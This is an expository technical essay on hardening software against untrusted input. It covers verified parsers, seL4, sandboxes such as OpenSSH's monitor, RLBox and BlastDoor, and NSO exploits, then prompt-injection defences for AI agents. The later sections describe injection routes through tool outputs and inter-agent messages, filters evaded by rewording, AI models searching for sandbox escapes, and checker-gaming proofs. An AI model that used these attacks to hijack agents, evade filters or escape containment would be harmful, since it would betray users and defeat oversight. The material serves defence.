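This matters for Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual computers on one physical machine. A customer who controls one virtual computer might use malformed network messages to attack the physical machine, and through it the other customers. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi, 2022) reports that Microsoft replaced the handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. The message format descriptions are 6,000 lines long, according to slides on the website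 of the IETF, an Internet standards body. From these, EverParse produced 30,000 lines of C and verified them in 82 seconds. The code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V.

Comparing EverParse with seL4's 25 person-years is partly unfair, because EverParse also took years to build. But its developers did the hard work once, for a narrow class of programs, and each new format now takes little work. The proof doesn't cover the code that acts on a message after the parser accepts it.

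### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013 a hired red team broke into its original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

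The engineers then rebuilt the important parts. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, describes a mission computer that ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the software that communicated with the ground and the flight controls. The other held the camera software, which ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux. The researchers proved several properties of the whole system, including memory safety and protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages.

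The red team could install its own code in the camera partition, which a real attacker would first have had to break into. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the team also had six weeks and more access to the helicopter's network than real attackers could expect. The team failed to break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation. DARPA later repeated the attack in flight, with two test pilots aboard. In 2021 it invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a quadcopter from the same programme, and they failed too, according to a mailing-list post by Gernot (2021).

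This is better evidence than most security products have, because the red team had already taken over the same helicopter before the changes. It doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, since the engineers also redesigned the system and added authentication. The partition was probably at least as important as any proof about flight code. Nobody had to verify Linux, because an attacker who controlled it could reach so little. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

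### Where verified systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these systems, several servers cooperate to store data or answer requests. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused them to return incorrect results.

The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there, according to a passage quoted in Faria (2017). The bugs it found were in the specifications, in the tools that the developers used to check and build the systems, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. For example, a proof might assume that the disk returns whatever the program last wrote to it. If the code that writes to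 the disk can lose data in a crash, the program can start from a state that the proof does not cover.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, observes that a specification can promise too little or too much. For example, suppose Ana's agent asks to pay a deposit, gets no reply, and asks again. If the specification requires only that each payment match a request, a server that pays twice counts as correct.

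A more recent case is kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which describes tests on a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The tests, run with Claude's help, used generated inputs. In 105 million runs, according to the extract on jmason.ie, the application code produced no memory errors. The tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

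Proof checkers can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean let a few lines pass as a proof of the theorem, whose genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The bug is more dangerous when the proof comes from a stranger who wants to get bad code accepted, or from an AI system trained to produce whatever the checker accepts. An agent that admits other agents' programs based on attached proofs should therefore run more than one checker, preferably small ones. Isabelle supports this by letting a separate small tool recheck its proofs.

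Hardware can break a guarantee even when the software and its proof are correct. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, where another program can detect them by measuring how long memory takes to respond. In 2018 researchers revealed that this flaw, called Spectre, could expose secrets on most modern processors. A proof can't rule out this leak if it assumes that instructions run one at a time, because that model leaves out the early steps. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences against Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown. Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026) explains that a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks was still in progress in June 2026.

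A designer can add a known fault to the model, as Dullien did by allowing the attacker to flip one bit. But each addition needs a new proof, and a designer can't add a fault that hasn't been discovered.

### Cheaper proofs and cheaper attacks

For most of seL4's history, few organizations could afford proofs on this scale, but language models have changed that. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. They converted each test into a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes can cause a failure, and Claude wrote the proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего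 ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's first proof. They apply to the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

Most of these theorems are much weaker than seL4's. They establish that a library won't make memory errors, but not that its results are correct, so a date library that reported every Monday as a Tuesday could still be verified. One exception is the zlib code in the Linux kernel, which Claude proved follows the published standard for the format.

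AI has also made flaws cheaper to find. VentureBeat reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that cost about $20,000. The run that found the bug cost less than $50. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that an OpenAI model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel by November 2026.

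Verified software has had the same scrutiny. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0. All of them were in unverified configurations or in code that the proofs don't cover. The location of these bugs is more informative than a comparison with the number of bugs in Linux, which is thousands of times larger than seL4. It fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in 2017, even though the search tools are now far more powerful.

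A separate Anthropic study, described by Antipov (2026) in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, suggests what limits AI verification now. The researchers tested whether AI could find 21 logic errors in old code from four widely used programs, whose developers had since fixed them. Logic errors make a program do the wrong thing without crashing it. In some trials, the model also received the rule that the code had broken.

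| Method | Errors found with the rule | Errors found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |

When given the broken rule, which is a piece of the specification, the model found every error by trying to prove the code correct. It missed more than half without the rule, and fuzzing found only one error even with it. The set is small, and newer models may have memorized some of the old bugs, but the effect of supplying the rule is large. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also conclude from their work at a verification company that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

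The same study shows that calling a program a "verifier" does not guarantee that it is correct. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel if they pass the safety checks of the eBPF verifier, which is ordinary handwritten code. Claude found more than a hundred ways in which those checks were unsound, including a flaw from 2020 that let a local user gain extra privileges.

### Can anyone specify the world?

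*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs for much more than kernels and parsers. Tegmark and Omohundro want artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, to provably satisfy requirements that humans have specified. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AI of this kind. The system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and precisely defined "guardrails" would block any action without one. Nobody would need to understand how the system thinks. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the proofs routine.

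That expectation looks good after 2026. The design also uses the fact that a small program can check a proof that only a very capable system could find. Ana could apply the design on a small scale by requiring her agent to prove that every slot it offers is free in her calendar.

The main objection is that nobody can write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which appeared before their proposal, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. Goertzel notes that a proof about the real world relies on current physics and could lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. The paper goes further and calls it impossible to prove a system safe, even if someone built a safe one.

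The developers of seL4 could prove deep properties of a complicated program because they designed it with the proof in mind, so "impossible" is too strong. A revision of physics is also a remote worry compared with the difficulty of defining harm. To prove that her agent will never tell Ben anything she would mind him knowing, Ana would need a formal account of what she minds, and of what Ben could infer from each answer. Engineers have modeled digital systems well enough for useful proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro have no comparable success to cite for social systems.

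A more modest reply is to prove properties only of narrow interfaces, for which people can write a complete specification. People invent message formats, so a format's description can cover every case. A talk on EverParse at the LangSec Workshop called verified parsers a "sweet spot" for making software more secure with little effort. Experience with Hyper-V supports this, as does the helicopter, where the engineers verified the boundary around Linux instead of Linux itself.

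The narrow approach can't deliver the general safety that Tegmark and Omohundro want. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. For Ana and Ben, engineers could prove that a message contains only a day, an hour and a yes or no, that the parser reads it in only one way, and that nothing else from Ana's calendar can enter a reply. If the agents may also add a sentence, such as a suggestion to meet near the station, the specification can require little more of that sentence than a maximum length.

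## Processing untrusted input in a sandbox

Ben may also attach a photo of the café or a PDF of the agenda. If nobody has proved that the software that opens such files is correct, Ana can still run it in an expendable part of her system. Boeing's rebuilt helicopter used this approach, so attackers who controlled its camera software could reach almost nothing else.

A parser check rejects bad input before other code acts on it, and a capability limits what a program may do. A sandbox isolates the decoder from everything else, and is designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls every instruction the decoder runs. Designers usually combine all three. Capabilities are a clean way to specify what a sandboxed program may use, and the code outside the sandbox has to parse whatever the program returns.

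### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server checks passwords and starts sessions for any user, so it needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything on the machine. A bug in its handling of network messages could therefore give a stranger the whole computer. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server into a privileged program, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. A login by password works like this:

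1. A client connects. The server creates a monitor for this connection, and the monitor creates a child. The child confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files, then switches to an otherwise unused account with no special powers.
2. The child and the client agree on encryption keys. The child needs some numbers from a file it can't open, so it asks the monitor for them. It also needs a signature to prove the server's identity. The monitor signs a digest of the exchange and returns the signature, but never the private key. At this stage, the child may make each of these requests only once.
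3. The child passes on the user's name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
4. The child passes on the password, and the monitor checks it. Nothing the child says can turn a wrong password into a right one.
5. The child hands over its working state, such as the encryption keys, and exits. The monitor starts a second child, which runs with the rights of the logged-in user and carries on from that state.

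The monitor is a finite-state machine that accepts only requests that fit the current step and shuts down if it receives any other. After login, the second child can still ask for a few privileged services, such as a new terminal. The monitor opens the terminal and passes the child the open connection, which acts as a capability.

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over the child completely. Before login, the attacker gets no files and can't interfere with the children that serve other people. The attacker can still open network connections from the machine, which is dangerous if other computers trust the machine's address. The attacker can also collect minor facts about the system, use up processor time, and send malformed requests to look for a bug in the monitor. To reduce this last risk, Provos and colleagues kept the list of requests short and the checks on them strict.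 After login, a hijacked child has only the rights of a logged-in user.

Privilege separation left 68% of the OpenSSH server's code, including libraries, running without privilege. Provos and colleagues estimate from this that two thirds of future bugs won't give an attacker extra privileges, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The server's actual bugs are better evidence. The new design would have prevented three earlier flaws from giving attackers extra privileges, including one in the compression library zlib that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also protected against two flaws discovered after the researchers had built it. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

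### Dropping everything except open files

Provos and colleagues had to remove the child's powers with Unix features meant for other purposes, and some powers remained. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues added capability mode, a Unix feature designed for removing a program's powers. According to Help Net Security's *Capsicum*, a program in this mode can't use global namespaces. These are system-wide sets of names, such as file paths, that a program ordinarily uses to request anything its user may access. The program keeps the files and connections it already has open, and other programs can pass it more. Each comes with specific rights, such as permission to read but not to write.

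If `cat` in Miller and Shapiro's example, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, entered capability mode before reading anything, a hostile `foo.txt` that took it over could still ruin `bar.txt` but couldn't open the user's mail. Watson and colleagues adapted several core utilities of the FreeBSD operating system and Google's Chromium browser to work this way. The drawback is that a programmer must work out in advance what a program will need once it reads hostile input, or provide a helper that can supply the rest later.

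### One library at a time

A browser already runs its renderer, the part that interprets web pages, in a sandboxed process. This protects the files on the user's disk, but much of the data people care about is now on websites. An attacker who takes over the renderer while it is showing a mailbox can read and send mail without escaping the sandbox. Many of the bugs that make this possible are in the dozens of third-party libraries that decode images, sound and fonts.

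*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen et al., 2020) describes RLBox, a system that gives these libraries their own sandboxes. One version runs a library in a separate process. In the other, the compiler adds checks that confine the library to its own region of memory, so it can stay in the renderer's process.

Confining the library is not enough, because the renderer's programmers trusted the data its libraries returned. For example, the JPEG decoding library reports which row of the image it has reached, and the renderer uses that number to decide where in memory to write the pixels. A hijacked library could report a row far below the bottom of the image and make the renderer, acting as a confused deputy, write outside the image's memory.

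RLBox therefore marks everything that comes from a library as *tainted*, along with anything the renderer computes from it. If the renderer's code bases a decision on a tainted value, the browser won't compile. The developer first has to write a validator, a short function that checks the value and removes the mark. For the row number, the validator can check that it is no greater than the picture's height. When the value is in memory that both sides share, RLBox copies it before the check to prevent double fetches, which EverParse also prevents.

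Narayan and colleagues measured the cost with six libraries in sandboxes:

| Measure | Checks added by the compiler | Separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Page loading time | 3% longer | 13% longer |
| Peak memory | 25% more | 18% more |
| One empty call to a library (0.02 microseconds without a sandbox) | 0.22 microseconds | 0.47 or 7.4 microseconds, depending on how the processes signal each other |

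The extra memory is temporary, since the browser can destroy a sandbox once it has decoded the file. Most JPEG images took 23% to 32% longer to decode with the compiler's checks. The most heavily compressed ones took about 80% longer, but this added less than 1.5 milliseconds.

Moving a library into a sandbox took a little over two days on average. The six libraries needed only 35 different validators of a few lines each, but writing them was the hardest part because the developer has to know what each value is supposed to mean. The same specification problem, on a larger scale, limits formal proofs. The protection also depends on the validators being correct. Narayan and colleagues assume they are, but warn that bugs at this boundary are easy to overlook and can nullify the sandbox.

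Mozilla now uses the compiler-based approach in the released version of Firefox. Its *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) lists five components isolated on every platform Firefox supports, including a spelling checker and two that handle fonts. Mozilla also began paying researchers who can escape the sandbox, even if they haven't found a bug in the library inside. It doesn't sandbox components that share too much memory with the rest of the browser or can't tolerate the delay that sandboxing adds.

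### The image decoder outside BlastDoor

Apple's iMessage is a harder case because anyone who knows a phone number can send that phone a complicated file, which the phone starts processing before its owner touches anything. In 2020 Apple moved most of this processing into a sandboxed service called BlastDoor. Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, spent about a week finding out how BlastDoor works.

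One process decrypts an incoming message and another passes the raw contents to BlastDoor. BlastDoor unpacks them, checks that each field has the right type, and returns a structured record with entries such as the text, participants and time. Apple wrote most of it in Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors, although some of the parsing still uses older C libraries. The sandbox blocks outgoing network connections and access to device drivers and nearly all files. According to a comment in its rules, the aim is to make BlastDoor "as close to compute-only as possible". If a message crashes the service, the system waits before restarting it and doubles the wait after each further crash, up to about 20 minutes. This delay makes attacks that depend on many guesses take hours instead of minutes.

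*FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton et al., 2021) reported an attack on iMessage, found on a Saudi activist's phone that was infected with NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. Beer and Groß (2021), writing for Project Zero, traced the attack to a minor feature. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop forever, and the code for this ran in a process outside BlastDoor, the iMessage sandbox. That process used a general image library that ignored the file's name and chose a decoder based on its contents, so a feature that needed only one decoder exposed more than twenty.

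The attackers used a bug in a decoder for an old format that compresses scanned documents. The format has no scripting language, but its decoder refines a page by applying simple logical operations to the bits of the image. Beer and Groß found that the attackers had arranged more than 70,000 drawing commands so that these operations acted as a small computer, which could add and compare 64-bit numbers. The rest of the attack ran on this computer, a weird machine made entirely from the decoder's own drawing operations.

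This attack never went through BlastDoor, so the sandbox itself did not fail. Apple later restricted the formats that the other process could open and moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor. A sandbox protects only against input processed inside it, so I would expect a designer to conclude that somebody has to find every path that a stranger's file can take.

### What comes back out

A sandboxed reader has to return results to be useful, and the channel that carries them is also an interface. Once an attacker compromises the reader, they control what it sends through that channel.

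The second half of FORCEDENTRY used such a channel. The vulnerable decoder ran in a process whose sandbox was looser than BlastDoor's and let it send requests to a more powerful service. Beer and Groß (2022) found that one request had a field that accepted almost any kind of object. The attackers sent an object that the service treated as instructions. This stage corrupted no memory, so protections against memory errors did not stop it. Beer and Groß conclude that whatever is reachable from inside a sandbox should be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable". The entry points in Apple's system were easy to list, but each accepted too many kinds of object for anyone to review them all.

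A later attack, BLASTPASS, did run inside BlastDoor. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, found that the attackers' code took over BlastDoor's connection to the main messaging process and began handling the messages that arrived next. Beer thinks it very likely that a further, encrypted stage contained a way out of the sandbox, but could not recover that stage. BlastDoor's parser was also less strict in one respect than the one available to ordinary apps, which rejected the malicious file as malformed. Beer concludes that isolating processes adds steps to an attack but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of code a stranger can reach. A sandbox is therefore a poor reason to relax the checks on its input.

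RLBox has also failed at its boundary. In 2026 Mozilla used AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to search Firefox for flaws, and in a single release it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a sample of the bugs, including an escape from RLBox through a gap in the logic that checks values as they cross to the trusted side. The models also tried repeatedly to escape the browser's main sandbox by tampering with objects that the privileged process relied on, as human researchers had done before. Those attempts failed because Mozilla had already frozen the objects by default instead of fixing each bug separately.

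The safest output for Ana is one so narrow that Ben gains nothing by hijacking the reader. Suppose a fresh sandboxed reader handles each of Ben's messages, holds none of Ana's data, and can return only a day, an hour and a yes or no, which a verified parser then checks. If Ben takes over the reader, he can make it return "Friday at five", but he could have proposed that time anyway. The argument fails if the same reader also handles Carol's messages, because Ben could then change what Carol appears to have said. OpenSSH avoids this by using a separate child process for each connection, whereas the malicious code in BLASTPASS could wait for later messages.

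Richer output is harder to make safe, and its safety depends on what receives it. RLBox can pass decoded pixels to the renderer without checking them, because the renderer only displays them. Narayan and colleagues judge that an attacker who controls an image decoder can at worst change how images look. But if Ana's agent shows the image to a language model, the pixels may spell out a prompt injection, even when the decoder and its sandbox both work perfectly.

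### Sandboxes for AI agents

Many AI agents write and run code, so a sandbox is an obvious precaution, but developers have not settled on one design. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files, restricted network access and resource limits. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that others have no sandbox. Some ask the user to approve risky actions. One uses a language model to score each action's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80. Approval and scoring are useful, but they only control whether an action starts and don't contain one that is wrongly allowed.

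The measured results are encouraging but narrow. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the IsolateGPT system isolates an assistant's third-party apps and lets them interact only through defined interfaces. It protected against compromised apps and data theft, and added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, combines a filter for dangerous commands with file-system snapshots, so that the agent's software can undo a failed action. The system stopped every high-risk command in Yan's tests and reversed every failed state, adding about 1.8 seconds per action. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that Yan did not compare it with any standard isolation tools. A rollback also restores only files, so it can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

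*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, notes that sandboxes have bugs of their own, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can break out of containers with planted flaws. Most published figures still come from people testing their own designs against attacks they chose. Mozilla's experience is a better guide to what a determined attacker can now do, because its models searched a mature, heavily tested sandbox and found several ways out.

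Even a perfect sandbox would not solve Ana's main problem. Narayan and colleagues chose to sandbox image and sound decoders because such libraries need very little authority. They considered a sandbox "largely ineffectual" for the browser's JavaScript engine, because whoever controls the engine already controls the web application. An agent that holds Ana's calendar and can write to Ben is in the same position as that engine. The calendar and the channel to Ben are both inside the agent's sandbox, so a prompt injection can misuse them without the agent leaving it.

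One response is to limit the agent's actions at the point where they take effect. The ceLLMate system, also described in the *Balkanization* survey, does this for browser agents. It controls the requests the browser sends rather than individual clicks, since any lasting change to a website has to arrive as a request. That can stop an agent from buying something when its task was only to compare prices. But it can't easily block a reply to Ben that reveals too much while allowing a good one, because both go to the same address. The alternative is to deny the model that reads Ben's text access to the calendar and the outgoing channel, and to restrict what it can pass to the model that has that access.

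## Letting only typed answers through from a model that reads untrusted text

Splitting an agent this way protects Ana only if nothing harmful passes from the model that reads Ben's emails to the model that holds her calendar. A paragraph of text could contain Ben's instructions, so several designs restrict the first model's answers to a few simple types, such as a number or a yes or no.

### Why free text is hard to check

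A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to a security researcher cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), models have no reliable way to enforce which of these has authority over the others. Ordinary computers once had a similar weakness. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that a processor can now mark part of its memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. A language model can't do this, because every token it reads may affect what it does next.

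Whether text counts as instructions or data also depends on the task. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide on the web and follow it, so the agent must take instructions from text a stranger wrote. If the guide is fake, the agent may install an attacker's program even though the guide contains no hidden command.

Operating systems avoid much of this trouble by having programs exchange typed messages, which a simple rule can accept or reject. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) observes that checking a message in ordinary language requires interpreting it, and only another language model can do that, and it would have the same weaknesses. The paper cites an experiment in which no known defence reliably stopped a model from writing the word "purple", whereas a rule for typed messages can easily block one kind of message.

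### Attacks on teams of agents

Injected text can spread when agents work together. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that fetch filings, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls something at least one agent reads, but doesn't control any agent. Paul and Nandy identified 14 routes of attack, tried 50 texts on each, and counted an attack as successful whenever an agent acted outside its role. They ran the tests on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate for each route.

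Attacks through the output of tools, such as a fetched document, succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and a filter at the system's outer edge never sees those messages. Four defences together reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. They were signed messages, checks on text entering or leaving each agent, tools restricted by role, and a monitor for unusual traffic. (The rates that Paul and Nandy list for their four categories average about 3.2%, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

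Signing alone reportedly cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is puzzling, since a hijacked agent would presumably still sign its messages. Newer models may be in less danger than the undefended rates suggest, but a persistent attacker could probably do more than the fixed set of texts shows.

Rewording an attack is an obvious way to get it past a filter. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) put a filter at every handoff in a team of agents. The filter compared each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocked close matches. In more than 5,700 runs with five models, no attack hidden in a tool's output succeeded with the filter, but only two of 150 succeeded without it. The filter had a larger effect on attacks in the user's prompt, cutting their success rate from 80% to 3% on one small open model and from 77% to 10% on another. When the attacker reworded the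 same instruction, however, 57% to 67% of attacks succeeded, about as many as with no filter.

*Trident* (2026) describes a test with a coordinator that delegates work to expert agents, all running GPT-4.1. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 36.7% of 90 runs. In 17 of the 90, an expert's report carried some of the attacker's text to the coordinator, which had never read the original document.

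Single agents are vulnerable too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate gives little security against attackers who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

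Filters and training help, and recent models resist most known attacks, but these defences fail against attackers who adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in the most robust models tested.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed to assume that the model reading untrusted text will be hijacked, as designers of sandboxes do with a decoder. A *quarantined model* reads the text and has no tools. A *privileged model* has the tools and never sees the text. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that moves text around under variable names. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, it works like this:

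1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `VAR1`. The privileged model learns only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `VAR2` to Ana, and the controller puts the summary on her screen.

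A command hidden in the email can hijack the quarantined model, which has no tools to misuse. The command can also end up in the summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary either. The attacker can still control what the summary says, which matters if Ana believes it. Dongol notes that the split stops injected tool calls but leaves injected content in any value the plan later uses.

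However, the privileged model can't base a decision on anything the quarantined model has read. It can show Ana an email from Ben or file it, but it can't compare the times Ben suggests with her calendar and accept one. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets the text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

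Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. In 2025 he described a design that uses this exception to find the month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. Instructions in a hostile file can change whether that file is sent, but they can't reach the coordinating agent.

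### Four types that may pass

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, develop this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only four types of data:

- integers
- decimal numbers
- yes-or-no values
- choices from a fixed list of phrases, which the designer has vetted beforehand

An answer can combine several of these in a form with named fields, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. It can also include a list, up to a small maximum length. The designer defines the form in advance, and the model provider's software forces the quarantined model to fill it in. Text that the privileged model doesn't need to read can still be passed under a variable name, as in Willison's pattern. The privileged model can send information freely to the quarantined model, because the quarantined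 model can't act on it.

For instance, Ben might write that he is free on Monday or Thursday at ten, and add a paragraph telling the agent to send him Ana's diary. The handoff contains two choices, "Monday 10:00" and "Thursday 10:00", and has no field that could hold the paragraph.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents. They built an undefended and a defended version of each, and tried to hijack both.

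| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, on a simulated site with about 1.2 million products. The researchers ran each of 500 requests five times and counted a task as completed if the agent bought a fully suitable product in at least three runs. The attacker adds text to one review of the right product, ordering the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged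 model sees the median of each score, the number of reviews, and the rest of the page. The privileged model loses little because it can still read the seller's description, and a shopper mainly needs reviews to learn whether buyers liked the product. The median also limits the effect of one hostile review when there are many honest ones.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with another simulated person. Each of 100 users has a week of one-hour slots from 8:00 to 17:00 every day, with 10 to 30 events. A hostile recipient replies by demanding the calendar's contents, and the attack succeeds if any email from the agent contains a marker planted in the private event descriptions. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the recipient's emails into a list of suggested slots. The privileged model compares the list with the calendar and either proposes other times or books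 the meeting. A further model, which never sees the recipient's emails, writes the reply. The suggested slots are all the privileged model needs from the emails, so the restriction removes no useful information here.

The bug-fixing agent receives a public bug report and must repair the program. The researchers used 180 real reports, and the attacker adds a request to create an extra file. The defended version works in several stages:

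1. The quarantined model reads the report and explores a copy of the code. Its handoff gives one of 52 categories of bug, the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "probably contains the bug".
2. A planning model that hasn't seen the report studies the places on the list and writes three plans for a repair.
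3. A judging model that has seen the report picks the best plan and returns only its number.
4. The privileged model repairs a clean copy of the code, using the handoff and the chosen plan.

The judge's role is ingenious because a model that has read the full report can choose among detailed English plans without writing any text that the privileged model reads. The agent still lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much these reports rely on ordinary language. A handoff can identify line 212 of a file and label the fault a "logic flaw", but it can't convey that a chart's labels should stay horizontal when the window shrinks. The planning model has to guess what the program should do, and if all three plans are based on wrong guesses, the judge can't correct them.

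The zeros in the table need careful interpretation because Jacob and colleagues used only one fixed attack text for each agent. They also measured completed tasks only when no attack was under way. The case for the defence therefore rests on its design, and the tests mainly confirm that the researchers built it correctly. The calendar test counts only leaked descriptions, so an agent could pass even if it revealed when its owner was free.

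The calendar test could not show whether an attack can carry over from one meeting to the next, because each simulated user arranged only one. When the agent books a meeting, it copies the recipient's description of the meeting into the calendar under a variable name, and the privileged model doesn't read it then. But the privileged model can read the calendar. Unless the designer hides such descriptions from it, it could read a command placed in one when it arranges the next meeting, much as Google's Gemini read the text in a meeting invitation. The system in *Trident* prevents this by treating anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted.

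### Counting the bits

The size of the opening left by a typed answer can be calculated. If an answer has $N$ possible values, it carries at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so it carries one bit. The calendar in Jacob and colleagues' test has nine slots on each of seven days, or 63 slots. An answer that names one slot carries $\log_2 63$, or about 6 bits. If the answer may be any set of slots, each of the 63 is either in the set or out of it, so there are $2^{63}$ possible answers and the answer carries 63 bits.

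| What may pass | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| One weekly slot | 63 | 6 |
| A set of up to five weekly slots | 7,666,240 | 23 |
| Any set of weekly slots | $2^{63}$ | 63 |
| One decimal in the usual computer format | $2^{64}$ | 64 |
| An email of 1,000 characters, using letters, digits and common symbols | $95^{1000}$ | 6,570 |

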